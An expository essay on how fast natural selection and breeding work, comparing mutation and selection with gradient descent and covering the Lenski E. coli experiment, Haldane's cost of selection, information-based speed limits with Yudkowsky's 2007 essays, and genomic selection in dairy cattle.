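Frank describes the law as a way of partitioning change and cautions that it is "not an empirical hypothesis". No experiment could contradict it, just as no bank statement could contradict the rule that a balance changes by deposits minus withdrawals. In the Price equation, fitness is calculated from how common each type became. Researchers can use the formula to make predictions only when they measure the slopes and variances beforehand and have reason to think those values will last.

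### Optimisers derived from a model population

Grimmer objects that Frank's law is "taxonomic rather than generative", meaning it classifies algorithms without identifying an evolutionary process that would produce them. Grimmer instead derives algorithms from a model population in which organisms reproduce asexually, mutations are equally likely in every direction, and an organism's fitness does not depend on how common other types are.

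Consider a cluster of similar organisms within this population. If *V* is the variance of the cluster, selection moves its average by *V* times the slope of log fitness, so the variance acts as a step size. Mutation then widens the cluster by μ². To keep the cluster narrow enough for one slope to describe it, Grimmer follows a randomly chosen part of it. By chance, the average of that part differs from the average of the whole, which adds noise with variance

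$$W = \mu^2 - (V_{\text{next}} - V_{\text{now}})$$

For example, suppose μ² is 0.001. Keeping the step size constant requires noise with a variance of 0.001, while reducing the step size from 0.010 to 0.008 requires a variance of 0.003. The step size can't grow by more than 0.001 per generation, because variance can't be negative.

Grimmer chooses clusters of different shapes to obtain stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a random sample of the data, and several methods that also adjust for curvature. Selection cannot reproduce Adam, because Adam's momentum moves parameters even where there is no slope. Grimmer's modified version of Adam uses past gradients only to amplify a current slope that points along the same line.

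The paper tests the modification on the Rosenbrock function, a standard two-parameter problem in which a narrow, curved ridge leads to a peak. Gradient ascent with evolutionary noise could not climb the ridge efficiently. The sides were so steep that the step size had to be about 0.000003, while mutation added a variance of 0.0001 per generation, so the search mostly wandered at random. Adam passed the test both with and without the modification, which is evidence that the modified version can still follow a narrow ridge. The paper does not include tests on a neural network or a comparison of the model with a living population.

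The derivation also does not imply that populations evolve as fast as good optimisers. The researcher sets the shape of the cluster by choosing which relatives to follow, and this choice does not affect the population. An efficient choice finds a lineage that improves quickly, but the population's average still includes the other lineages and moves no faster than before.

### When random mutation approximates a gradient

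Mutation and selection can follow a gradient on average without anyone calculating it. Suppose a parent produces an exact copy and a mutant, and only one of them survives. Suppose also that mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, that fitness depends only on the genome, and that a fitter mutant is more likely to survive.

Any mutation can be divided into a part along the gradient and a sideways part at right angles to it. Every mutation has an equally likely counterpart with the same part along the gradient and the opposite sideways part. If the mutations are tiny, the two are equally fit, so their sideways parts cancel on average. Uphill mutations survive more often than downhill ones, so the average surviving mutation points exactly along the gradient.

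The argument also works for a larger population if each mutation either spreads to everyone or disappears before the next one arises. It still works when many mutations spread at once if the organisms reproduce sexually, the mutations' effects are too small to change one another's value, and an organism's fitness does not depend on what the rest of the population is like.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, derived the step size for a single neural network. Their method adds a random number with standard deviation σ to each parameter. It keeps any change that does not raise the loss, and keeps a change that raises the loss by Δ*U* with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta U}$. Here β sets how strict the selection is and is unrelated to Lande's slopes. For small σ, the network follows gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2, plus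 noise.

If the method rejects every change that raises the loss, the average movement along the gradient is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 0.4σ per trial. This average is the same on steep and gentle slopes, whereas a plain gradient step gets smaller as the slope flattens.

The researchers tested the theory by training small networks to reproduce a sine wave. The average of 1,000 mutation runs closely followed the path of gradient descent in a network with 90 parameters, as did the average of 100 runs in a network with 7,489 parameters in eight hidden layers. The match was closer for smaller mutations. Moderately large mutations could still train the network, but along a different path, and very large ones could not train it.

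"On average" matters here because any single trial is mostly noise. According to the formulas of Whitelam and colleagues, the random part of a typical trial in the larger network is about 150 times as long as the average movement along the gradient. Over many trials, the random parts partly cancel while the movement along the gradient adds up.

*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) describes a different way to reach the gradient, which is to try many random changes from the same starting point and keep the best. As the number of tries approaches infinity and the size of the changes approaches zero, the best change approaches the step that stochastic gradient descent would take. The biological model behind the method assumes strong selection and mutations rare enough to compete one at a time.

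An infinite population is harder to approximate when there are more parameters. With three parameters, a quarter of random directions lie within 60 degrees of the gradient, but with 100 parameters fewer than one in ten million do.

### Where the resemblance breaks down

A gradient step depends only on the slope at the current point, while a large mutation succeeds or fails according to the fitness where it lands. A large mutation can therefore jump across a dip in fitness that would stop gradient steps, but it can also fail where a gradient step would succeed.

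Suppose a network contains two identical copies of a component, and performance falls sharply if the copies differ. Let *a* and *b* be the same parameter in each copy, and let performance be

$$U = \frac{a+b}{2} - 1000(a-b)^2$$

If *a* = *b* at the start, a mutation that raises *a* alone by 0.05 adds 0.025 to performance but incurs a penalty of 2.5. Any change larger than 0.0005 to one copy makes performance worse, and random changes to both copies will rarely match closely enough to avoid the penalty. The duplication therefore protects the component against most mutations.

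It gives no protection against a gradient. The penalty has a slope of zero where the copies are equal, so the gradient is ½ for each parameter. A step with η = 0.1 raises both by 0.05, and performance improves with no penalty. People who think of gradient descent as faster random mutation would probably expect the component to survive training unchanged.

The example is consistent with the small-mutation results, because a mutation that raises one copy by less than 0.0005 improves performance. Selection could also change both copies together if a single gene controlled them, just as one mutation can lengthen both of an animal's legs.

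Competition between asexual lineages causes another difference. If one lineage gains a mutation that improves the first trait and another gains one that improves the second, they cannot combine the mutations by interbreeding, so when one lineage takes over, the population loses the other's improvement. A gradient step can improve both traits at once. The resemblance also weakens when fitness depends on what other organisms do, because the slope then changes as the population changes.

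Biased mutation can alter the path in two ways. Selection moves a parameter more slowly if its mutations are smaller than those of other parameters. In the formula of Whitelam and colleagues, making a parameter's mutations ten times smaller makes its step size 100 times smaller, the same ratio as between the two traits in the example of Lande's equation. Mutations that tend to push a parameter in one direction add to *b* in Frank's equation, and that direction may be away from improvement.

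Two methods with the same average path can have different noise, so they may explore different alternatives around that path. The noise in stochastic gradient descent comes from sampling the data. If two parameters have gradients that always rise and fall together from one training example to the next, sampling errors move the parameters together, whereas mutations that are equally likely in every direction move them independently.

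### What the shared form implies about speed

For a small step, the gain in log fitness is the slope for each trait multiplied by the distance moved, summed over the traits. In the example with two traits, selection gains 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.0101. The gradient step gains 0.02, about twice as much, when η is 1, but only 0.002, about a fifth as much, when η is 0.1. The shared equation does not determine η or *G*, so it cannot be used to show which process is faster.

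The experiments of Whitelam and colleagues illustrate the same problem. They conclude that mutation and gradient descent converge in the same way, but they rescaled time to make the comparison. In the test with 90 parameters, they counted one mutation trial as a tenth of a gradient step. The gradient steps could also have been larger, since a tenfold larger step size gave the same results. With that step size, one gradient step would make as much progress as 100 mutation trials, although a gradient step takes more computing than a trial.

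The equation implies that neither process can make steady progress without a slope. Frank describes a simplified version of a model by Hinton and Nowlan in which each organism inherits a string of 20 zeros and ones. Only one of the roughly one million possible strings gives any advantage, so selection has nothing to act on until an organism happens to inherit it.

Hinton and Nowlan then let each organism change its string at random during its lifetime. Organisms that find the right string leave more offspring, but those offspring inherit the parent's original string. An organism that starts closer to the right string is more likely to find it, so closer strings now have higher expected fitness and selection can improve the inherited strings gradually. Learning therefore speeds up evolution even though mutations remain undirected.

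The equation also does not give how long a step takes, which for living things depends on the generation time. Over many generations, the speed of natural selection also depends on how quickly mutation replaces the variation that selection uses up.

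## What limits the speed of natural selection

New mutations replace the variation that selection uses up, but chance eliminates most of the helpful ones while they are still rare.

### One helpful mutation, from origin to fixation

Suppose a mutation with a selection coefficient of 0.03 appears in one member of an asexual population of 100,000. Its carrier leaves 1.03 surviving offspring on average, while the others leave 1. The actual number varies by chance, and under the usual model of that variation (a Poisson distribution) the carrier leaves no offspring at all 36% of the time. If π is the probability that a lineage founded by one carrier lasts, then

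$$1-\pi = e^{-(1+s)\pi}$$

A new mutation with a small fitness advantage *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, a result Haldane published in 1927. A mutation with a 3% advantage therefore has about a 6% chance of spreading. Population size makes almost no difference, because the risk of losing the mutation by chance is nearly gone once 100 individuals carry it.

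If the mutation survives, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 3% per generation. It starts at about 1 to 100,000, and the mutation reaches fixation, meaning that everyone carries it, when the ratio is about 100,000 to 1. The ratio has to grow by a factor of *N*², so the time is

$$T \approx \frac{2\ln N}{s}$$

which is 768 generations here. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, uses the same example. The formula somewhat overstates the time, because mutations that survive have usually spread unusually fast while rare, and chance also speeds up the loss of the last non-carriers. Allowing for both gives an average of about 620 generations. A population five times as large needs only 14% longer by the simple formula, whereas a mutation with a third of the advantage takes three times as long.

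The mutation also has to arise. If copying errors change a given letter of DNA once in 100 million copies, a particular change appears about once every 1,000 generations in this population. Only 6% of those appearances succeed, so the average wait for a successful one is about 17,000 generations, much longer than the spread itself. An engineer who could write the change into 1% of the population would avoid the wait and nearly all the risk of early loss, and the mutation would then take about 540 generations to spread. This large advantage for directed variation applies to one specific mutation. Natural selection can usually use many different ones, so the wait for *any* helpful mutation is much shorter.

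The 768 generations are the time one mutation takes to spread, which does not by itself determine how fast improvements accumulate. If a hundred mutations could spread at the same time, the population would gain a hundred improvements in about the time it takes to gain one. Whether they can depends mainly on whether the organisms exchange genes.

### Competition between helpful mutations

Let *U* be the number of new helpful mutations per individual per generation. A population of *N* produces *NU* of them each generation, about 2*s* of those survive, and each survivor eventually raises the logarithm of average fitness by about *s*. The speed of adaptation is therefore

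$$v \approx 2NUs^2$$

Doubling the population doubles the speed, provided that each successful mutation finishes spreading before the next one begins.

In a large asexual population, the next one begins too soon. Lineages with different helpful mutations then compete until one drives out the other, which biologists call clonal interference. A mutation now succeeds only if it arises in a lineage that is already among the fittest and picks up further mutations quickly enough to stay ahead. For mutations that all have the same advantage, Michael Desai and Daniel Fisher derived the speed in 2007:

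$$v \approx s^2\,\frac{2\ln(Ns)-\ln(s/U)}{\left[\ln(s/U)\right]^2}$$

The speed of adaptation depends on population size only through a logarithm. With *s* at 0.03 and one helpful mutation per 100,000 births, log fitness rises per 1,000 generations by about 0.018 in a population of 1,000, where the first formula still roughly applies, by 0.18 in a population of a million, and by 0.37 in a population of a billion. The largest population is a million times the size of the smallest but adapts only about 20 times as fast, because nearly all its helpful mutations die out.

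### How recombination joins gains

Sexual reproduction lets an individual inherit one helpful mutation from its mother and another from its father. With this shuffling of genes, called recombination, two lineages no longer have to compete until one is gone. If recombination is frequent enough, the first formula applies again and speed rises in proportion to population size. This holds only up to a point, because mutations close together on a chromosome rarely separate and still interfere with each other.

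Nick Colegrave tested this in 2002 with *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled alga that can reproduce with or without sex. Sex increased the rate of adaptation, and the advantage was greater in larger populations, as the theory predicts. In 2016 Michael McDonald, Daniel Rice and Desai compared sexual and asexual yeast over about 1,000 generations and sequenced the populations' DNA as they evolved. The sexual populations adapted faster, although they mated only about once every 90 generations. Recombination separated their helpful mutations from harmful ones. In the asexual populations, helpful mutations competed with one another, and harmful mutations sometimes reached fixation because they happened to be in a successful lineage.

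Simulations in *A mathematical analysis of the evolutionary benefits of sexual reproduction* (2015) also found an advantage for sex in many kinds of model population. But recombination breaks up combinations of mutations as well as creating them, so it can slow adaptation when mutations help only alongside certain others.

### The long-term experiment with *E. coli*

The best measurements of asexual adaptation come from an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with 12 populations of *E. coli*, all from one ancestral strain. Each day researchers move 1% of every culture into fresh liquid with a small amount of glucose, and the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations they freeze samples. The frozen bacteria survive, so researchers can later thaw an ancestor and grow it in the same flask as its descendants. They measure fitness as the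 descendants' growth rate in that flask divided by the ancestor's.

Fitness rose in steps over roughly the first 2,000 generations, as Lenski (2017), in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, describes, because mutations with large benefits took over one after another. Progress then slowed. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to 50,000 generations of data. One is a hyperbola, which levels off at a maximum fitness of 1.70. The other is a power law, which keeps rising ever more slowly:

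$$w = (0.00515\,t+1)^{0.095}$$

Here *w* is fitness and *t* is the number of generations. The two curves are close together for a long time:

| Generation | Fitness, power law | Fitness, hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.26 | 1.22 |
| 10,000 | 1.46 | 1.49 |
| 20,000 | 1.55 | 1.57 |
| 40,000 | 1.66 | 1.63 |
| 60,000 | 1.72 | 1.65 |

The power law fitted better, and Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) tested it on new data in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations. (The other three no longer suited the standard test, in one case because the bacteria had evolved the ability to eat citrate, another ingredient of the liquid.) All nine had improved between generations 40,000 and 60,000, by an average of 5.1%. The power law had predicted 3.9% and the hyperbola 1.3%. Even from the hyperbola's value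 at generation 40,000, a 5.1% gain takes fitness above the hyperbola's maximum. There may be a higher maximum, but the experiment had shown no sign of one.

Even so, the bacteria's improvement slowed greatly. They gained about 19% in the first 1,000 generations, according to the power law, but the measured gain after generation 40,000 was only about 0.26% per 1,000 generations.

Three of the nine populations had evolved mutation rates roughly 100 times the original. According to figures from Lenski and colleagues, these three gained an average of 5.9% in fitness between generations 40,000 and 60,000, against 4.7% for the other six. They should have been far ahead if the supply of mutations set the pace. Three populations are too few for a precise comparison, but clonal interference would produce a difference this small, since *U* also appears only inside logarithms in the second formula.

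Later genetic studies help explain why progress slowed without stopping. Benjamin Good and colleagues sequenced the populations through 60,000 generations and reported in 2017 that helpful mutations arose and competed throughout. In 2024 Alejandro Couce and colleagues measured the effects of disrupting each gene in bacteria from different stages of the experiment. The share of harmful disruptions changed little over 50,000 generations, but very helpful ones became much rarer. A helpful mutation also tends to help less in a bacterium that is already fitter.

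The experiment had reached 73,500 generations when the COVID-19 pandemic forced the researchers to freeze it, according to *The stagnation paradox*, and it has since resumed. The same article explains that a fitness of 1.7 describes how the evolved bacteria perform when they compete with their ancestor for the same glucose, though it is commonly misread to mean that they grow 70% faster alone. In separate flasks, the evolved populations produce fewer but larger cells than the ancestor.

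### Haldane's cost of selection

In 1957 Haldane proposed a limit that would apply even to a population with plenty of helpful mutations. For one version of a gene to replace another, the carriers of the old version have to die or fail to reproduce, and a species can withstand only a limited number of such losses.

In organisms with one copy of each gene, if *p* is the share with the new version, selection removes about *s*(1 − *p*) of the population each generation. Adding this up from the starting share *p*₀ until fixation gives

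$$D = \ln\frac{1}{p_0}$$

The total number of individuals that selection must remove to replace one gene variant with another (a substitution) does not depend on the strength of selection, because stronger selection removes more individuals per generation but finishes sooner. If one in 100,000 individuals carries the new variant at the start, the total is 11.5 times the size of the population. The total is higher in organisms with two copies of each gene, and Haldane took 30 times the population size as typical. If a species can lose 10% of its members per generation to this selection, each substitution takes 300 generations. At that rate, our ancestors could have made only about 900 substitutions since they separated from the ancestors of chimpanzees, assuming 6.5 million years and 25 years per generation.

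One response was to accept Haldane's limit. Motoo Kimura argued in 1968 that proteins had changed much faster than the limit allows, so most of the changes must have been neutral, spreading by chance and not counting toward the limit. Many biologists now think that most DNA changes are neutral or nearly so. This removes much of the conflict between the limit and the data, but leaves open whether *helpful* changes are really as limited as Haldane calculated.

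Other biologists disputed the calculation. Many animals would die from lack of food or space whatever genes the population carried, and selection can influence which ones die without adding deaths. A change in the environment may also favour a gene version that is already fairly common. If that version starts at 1% of the population, the cost in the simple case is 4.6 rather than 11.5. Warren Ewens objected that the calculation compares everyone with an ideal individual that has every helpful gene version, and no such individual exists in a real population.

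Haldane's limit in effect adds up the deaths for each gene separately. In 1967 and 1968, several biologists, including John Maynard Smith, made the most important reply, which is that one death can count towards many substitutions. The clearest case is truncation selection, in which the individuals below some cut-off in overall quality die and the rest reproduce equally.

Suppose that 10,000 genes each have a good and a bad version, both at 50%, with equal and independent effects. If 10% of the population dies and each death is due to the bad version of a single gene, each good version can have a survival advantage of only about 0.002%. If the 10% with the fewest good versions die instead, each good version has an advantage of about 0.4%, nearly 200 times as much for the same number of deaths. Recombination lets this continue for many generations by producing new individuals with unusually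 many or few good versions.

Natural selection rarely has a sharp cut-off, since a healthy animal can still drown or be eaten. Breeders do use one, so the reply holds fully for a herd or a crop. In the wild it holds to the extent that competition removes the individuals with the worst overall combination of genes. I think these replies are enough to reject 300 generations as a general limit, although it may be about right for a species in which few genes are under strong selection.

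### Limits in bits per generation

Related work measures adaptation as information. One bit is the amount needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (Kimura, 1961) defined the information in a gene by how improbable the gene would be without selection. If one individual in 1,024 has a gene version and selection spreads it to everyone, the population gains 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰.

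This gain in information is the logarithm of 1/*p*₀, which is Haldane's cost in different units. Information can therefore accumulate only in proportion to the fitness lost through selection. Kimura estimated that loss at 0.199 per generation, which gives 0.29 bits per generation, or about 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. This result depends on Haldane's assumption that each substitution has a separate cost.

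Robert Worden derived a similar limit in 1995 and defended it in a later note, Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*. Worden counts information in the organism's visible traits rather than in its DNA. A species in which everyone has blue eyes has one bit more than a species divided equally between blue and brown. If each pair of parents has *N* offspring, of which two survive, the long-run limit is

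$$\log_2(N/2)$$

bits per generation, or one bit for four offspring. The rate can be higher for a short time if a species recovers something it once had, as when descendants of blind moles switch their eyes back on. Worden argues that the limit also applies to sexual species but acknowledges that the mathematics was not rigorous.

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999. In his model, a genome has *G* positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Every generation, the population doubles and the fitter half survives. The population gains at most about one good position per generation without recombination, but on the order of √*G* with it. In random genomes with 100 million positions, the number of good ones has a standard deviation of 5,000, and keeping the better half raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations, or 4,000. Mating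 then reshuffles the genomes and restores most of the variation, so selection can raise the average by nearly as much in the next generation.

Worden calls the assumption of additive fitness absurd, arguing that protein folding depends on many parts at once, and that a chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme does not work, so fitness is closer to a product than a sum. Multiplicative fitness is a weaker objection than it seems, because selection that keeps the better half depends only on how individuals rank. Ranking them by a product is the same as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms of its factors, as long as no factor is zero. The objection is much stronger for parts that are useless without one another.

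In an example of Worden's, a new sense organ needs 40 bits, which evolve in ten stages of 4 bits, each with a 2% advantage. Each stage takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population, so all ten take about 1,300, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. This calculation holds if each stage is useless until the previous one is common. If each stage is useful by itself, recombination allows all ten to spread together, in roughly the time needed for one. How fast sexual populations can gain information therefore depends heavily on epistasis.

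Part of the disagreement also comes from counting different things. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, compare the probability of each outcome with selection, ψ, to its probability without selection, φ:

$$D = \sum_u \psi(u)\log_2\frac{\psi(u)}{\varphi(u)}$$

If selection fully determines one letter of DNA out of four possibilities, *D* is 2 bits. If it makes a letter only slightly more likely, *D* is a small fraction of a bit. In MacKay's example, the first generation raises the share of good versions at each position from 50% to 50.004%. This adds 4,000 good positions but increases *D* by only about half a bit over the whole genome. *D* grows with the square of the bias, so the second generation adds about 1.4 bits and the third about 2.3. Selection would set all 100 million positions in about 20,000 generations, an average of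 5,000 bits per generation. The gain per generation starts below Worden's limit and then far exceeds it.

Hledík and colleagues also prove an upper limit that does not require additive fitness:

$$\Delta D \le kN\langle C\rangle$$

*N* is now the size of the population, and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. *C* measures how much fitness varies between individuals. If half the population reproduces equally and the other half doesn't reproduce, *C* is 1 bit. A sexual population of 10,000 could then gain at most 20,000 bits in a generation.

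The older limits were lower by a factor of about *N* because they assumed that chance played no part in evolution. Selection strong enough to make a gene version certain to spread produces only one bit per unit of *C*, because much of its effect is to speed up the spread, which does not change the final outcome. Weak selection barely changes how a gene version spreads but still shifts the odds of the final outcome, and can produce up to *N* bits per unit of *C*. Natural selection is therefore most efficient when it acts weakly on a great many genes at once, and much of the inherited variation in traits such as height appears to be organised this way.

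Real populations may fall far below this upper limit. Hledík and colleagues calculate that selection could in principle specify 10% of the human genome in a million generations. They assume an effective population size of 10,000, meaning that the population loses variation by chance as fast as an idealised population of 10,000. They think it unlikely that selection achieved this much, because some of it was probably strong and some would have reversed earlier gains. Biologists have not settled on one measure of information, and Peck (2025) proposes another in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*

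### How the limits entered discussions of AI

Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, used these limits in 2007 to argue that natural selection is a weak designer compared with human intelligence. *Evolutions Are Stupid* contrasts the 768 generations a 3% improvement takes to spread with the afternoon a programmer takes to design a hundred interdependent parts. Yudkowsky also considers a mutation B that gives a 5% advantage, but only to carriers of another mutation, A. While 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, and B has a 0.1% chance of fixation. The parts of a complex adaptation therefore have to spread one after another.

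The formulas are standard and the argument about dependent parts is sound. The comparison with the programmer is a weaker guide to speed because it matches the time one mutation takes to spread against a person's total output. A sexual population can spread many independent improvements during the same 768 generations. The comparison also leaves out the resources needed for testing, and one commenter pointed out that random changes may be worth trying if each test requires few enough resources.

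The next day's essay, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (Yudkowsky, 2007), made the stronger claims that mammals gain at most about one bit per generation and that copying errors limit the useful part of the human genome to 25 megabytes. Yudkowsky reasoned that each harmful mutation has to cause one death. If selection can remove about one mutation per generation and errors affect one DNA letter in 100 million, selection can protect about 100 million letters, which is 25 megabytes at two bits per letter. This mattered for AI because the instructions for the brain's learning methods would have to fit within that limit. In the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that, if the argument was right, computers might surpass billions of years of evolution more easily than people expected.

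Readers soon cited MacKay's result. Yudkowsky tested the argument by simulating a sexual population, found that the results did not match it, and added a warning to the essay. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, rewrote the program and reported that the amount of information selection could maintain rose with the inverse *square* of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte calculation but still thought that about one bit per generation fitted the history of life.

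Later theory supports the warning. According to Hledík and colleagues, Chris Watkins derived an inverse-square relationship in 2008 for large sexual populations with weak selection, and this agrees with Dai's simulation. For smaller populations, weak selection with recombination can maintain about *N*/μ bits per unit of *C*, where μ is the mutation rate per letter. With 10,000 individuals and one error per 100 million letters, that is a trillion bits, far more than the 6 billion the human genome can hold. Linkage between genes, epistasis and strong selection would reduce the figure, but copying errors alone do not impose a 25-megabyte limit. A limit closer to Yudkowsky's does apply to asexual organisms, which can maintain only about ln(*N*)/μ bits however strong selection is.

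The one-bit limit fails as a general rule for the same reason. Yudkowsky doubted that removing half of a well-mixed population could add more than one bit to its gene frequencies. In MacKay's model, this limit holds in the first generation but not in later ones. One bit per generation may still be a reasonable guess at the average rate in nature, where selection often changes direction and mostly preserves what earlier selection produced.

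The correction matters less to the argument about AI than to the biology. The entire human genome holds about 750 megabytes, or 30 times Yudkowsky's figure, so whatever it specifies about the brain has to fit within that.

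## How fast breeding works and where it slows

A breeder who breeds only from the best tenth of a herd applies a sharp cut-off, which natural selection rarely does. Mutations are as undirected in the herd as in the wild, so any extra speed has to come from the choice of parents. It depends on how few animals breed, how reliably the breeder identifies the best ones, and how young they are when they reproduce.

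### The breeder's equation

Breeders usually write the breeder's equation, which is Lande's equation for a single trait, as

$$R = h^2 S$$

The selection differential, *S*, is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the population they came from. The response, *R*, is the average of their offspring minus that population average.

Suppose that yearly milk yield in a herd has a standard deviation of 1,000 kg and a heritability of 0.25, and that the breeder keeps the top 10%. If yields follow a normal distribution, the top 10% average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. Breeders call this number the intensity of selection, *i*. *S*, the selected animals' average advantage over the herd, is then 1,755 kg. Because heritability is 0.25, the next generation should average 439 kg more than the last, a quarter of *S*. Keeping only the top 1% raises *i* to 2.67, so selecting ten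 times as strictly increases the response by only about half.

A breeder with a business to run cares more about gain per year:

$$\Delta G = \frac{i\,r\,\sigma_A}{L}$$

An animal's breeding value is the additive genetic merit it can pass on, and σ_A is the standard deviation of breeding values in the population. The accuracy, *r*, is the correlation between estimated and true breeding values. The generation interval, *L*, is the average age of parents when their offspring are born.

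In the example, a quarter of the variance is additive, so σ_A is 500 kg. If the breeder judges each animal only by its own yield, the accuracy is the square root of the heritability, or 0.5. Multiplying 1.755 by 0.5 and by 500 gives 439 kg again. With a generation interval of five years, the gain is 88 kg a year. Halving the interval doubles the gain to 175 kg a year if the accuracy stays the same.

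Strictly, these formulas hold for only one generation, because selection changes how common each gene version is and therefore changes the heritability. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, explains that breeders get round this by assuming that infinitely many genes each have an infinitesimal effect, so that selection hardly changes how common any one version is. The assumption is biologically unrealistic, but predictions based on it have worked well for dairy cattle for decades.

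### Long records in maize, chickens and cattle

The longest record comes from Illinois, where researchers have bred maize for high and low oil content in the kernel since 1896. After 100 generations, one per year, the high-oil line was still gaining oil. The low-oil line had stopped changing because its oil content was already almost 0%. The researchers also reversed the direction of selection in some lines, and these lines responded too. The earlier generations of selection had therefore not used up the variation needed to go back.

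At generation 70, geneticists crossed the high and low lines to find the genes behind the 17-percentage-point difference between them. According to Hill, they estimated that about 50 regions of the genome contributed, each by no more than about 0.3 points, and that the effects essentially added up. The infinitesimal assumption supposes infinitely many genes, but it works reasonably well with this many.

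Meat chickens, or broilers, have changed faster. Researchers kept a strain from 1957 and later raised it beside the commercial birds of the day on the same feed. The table gives the average weights at eight weeks that Hill reports:

| Trial | 1957 strain (kg) | Commercial birds (kg) | Difference (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 0.79 | 3.11 | 2.32 |
| 2001 | 0.81 | 3.95 | 3.14 |

The older strain's weight barely differed between trials, so the widening gap was due to breeding. In comparisons on old and modern feeds, genetics accounted for at least 80% of the change since 1957. Whether progress slowed depends on the measure. Breeding added about 68 grams a year to the birds' weight up to 1991 and 82 grams a year over the next decade, but the percentage gain fell from about 4% a year to about 2% because the birds were already much heavier.

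Breeders can run the same kind of test on crops by growing old varieties from stored seed. In trials of US maize varieties released over the 70 years from 1930, yield rose by about 1% per year of release.

In dairy cattle, it is harder to separate breeding from better feed and care. US Holsteins averaged 5,859 kg of milk in 1957, and *Influence of herd and environmental factors and phenotypic trends* puts the average for all US dairy cows at 11,000 kg in 2024. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, which runs the national genetic evaluations, estimates the genetic part in *2025 Genetic Base Change* (2025). It compares Holstein cows born in 2020 with those born in 2015 and finds that the merit a cow transmits to her offspring rose by 752 pounds. A cow transmits half her breeding value, so breeding value rose by 1,504 pounds over the five years, or about 136 kg a year. This is between the 88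 kg and 175 kg of the worked example.

### Genomic selection

The generation interval is hard to shorten in dairy cattle because bulls give no milk, so breeders can't measure a bull's merit directly. Traditionally, they waited until his daughters had grown up, calved and been milked. This progeny test was accurate but took years. Breeders could instead use the records of the bull's ancestors, but these give full brothers the same predicted value, even though each brother inherits a different mix of their parents' genes.

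Genomic selection uses DNA to tell brothers apart. Geneticists first read the DNA of many thousands of animals with known performance at a large number of markers, which are positions where cattle commonly differ by one letter. They estimate how much each version of a marker raises or lowers the trait, then read the same markers in a newborn calf and add up the estimates. A marker need not affect milk yield itself if it is close to a gene that does, because the calf will usually inherit the two together. The US evaluations use 78,964 markers (Wiggans and Carrillo, 2022, *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*).

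The US Department of Agriculture tested early genomic predictions against the later performance of bulls' daughters. For milk yield, predictions from ancestors alone had an accuracy of 0.32. Adding genetic markers raised the accuracy to between 0.56 and 0.58.

*Assessment of Genetic and Health Management of Tunisian Holstein Dairy Herds* reports that the interval between bulls and their offspring fell from seven years to less than two and a half. In the yearly formula, a progeny test with an assumed accuracy of 0.9 gives 0.9 divided by seven, or 0.13 per year. Selecting young bulls on ancestry alone also gives 0.13, because the shorter wait only makes up for the lower accuracy. Selecting them with markers gives 0.57 divided by 2.5, or 0.23. Genomic selection is faster because it made young bulls worth using, although its predictions are less accurate than a good progeny test.

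Wiggans and Carrillo measure the result by net merit, an index that combines economically important traits into expected lifetime profit. Among Holstein bulls entering service, average net merit rose by $13 a year from 2000 to 2004, $40 a year from 2005 to 2009, and $85 a year after that. They attribute the doubling from $40 to $85 mainly to the shorter generation interval. The earlier increase from $13 to $40 came before most breeders used genomic selection, so other improvements in breeding also made a large difference.

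The faster pace has continued. CDCB's comparison of cows born in 2015 and 2020 gives a gain of $404, or $81 a year, although it uses a slightly different formula for profit. Alta Genetics (2025), a company that sells bull semen, reports that most traits improved more over those five years than in any of the three previous five-year comparisons.

Breeders cannot shorten the time between generations much further, however. Wiggans and Carrillo note that the parents of young bulls are now close to the minimum age at which cattle can reproduce. The marker estimates also go out of date, because recombination can separate a marker from the gene it used to accompany. The evaluations therefore need a constant supply of new milk records.

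### How variation runs out and returns

A small breeding population loses variation by chance, because some gene versions, including helpful ones, happen not to pass to any offspring. If the effective population size is *Ne*, chance removes a fraction 1/(2*Ne*) of the additive variance per generation. In 1960 the geneticist Alan Robertson worked out what this implies for the total response. If the response in each generation is proportional to the variance that remains, the responses form a shrinking series:

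$$R_{\text{total}} = R_1\left[1 + \left(1-\tfrac{1}{2N_e}\right) + \left(1-\tfrac{1}{2N_e}\right)^2 + \dots\right] = 2N_e R_1$$

The original variation can therefore give at most about 2*Ne* times the first generation's response. Half of that total arrives within about 1.4*Ne* generations.

According to Hill, some modern cattle breeds have an effective size of around 100, although they contain millions of animals, because breeders use a few bulls very widely through artificial insemination. In the worked example, Robertson's limit would be 200 × 439 kg, or about 88 tonnes of milk per cow per year, which is more than any cow could eat enough to produce. The model assumes there is always another gene version that adds a little more milk, and that the cow's body can always use it. For a trait like milk yield, a physical limit or a shortage of useful gene versions would stop progress well before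 chance had removed all the variation.

Meanwhile, mutation adds new variation. Measurements in many species and traits put the supply at about 0.1% of the environmental variance per generation, where environmental variance is the part of the variation that genes do not cause. This sounds negligible, but it accumulates until chance removes variance as fast as mutation adds it. The additive variance then settles at

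$$V_A = 2N_e V_m$$

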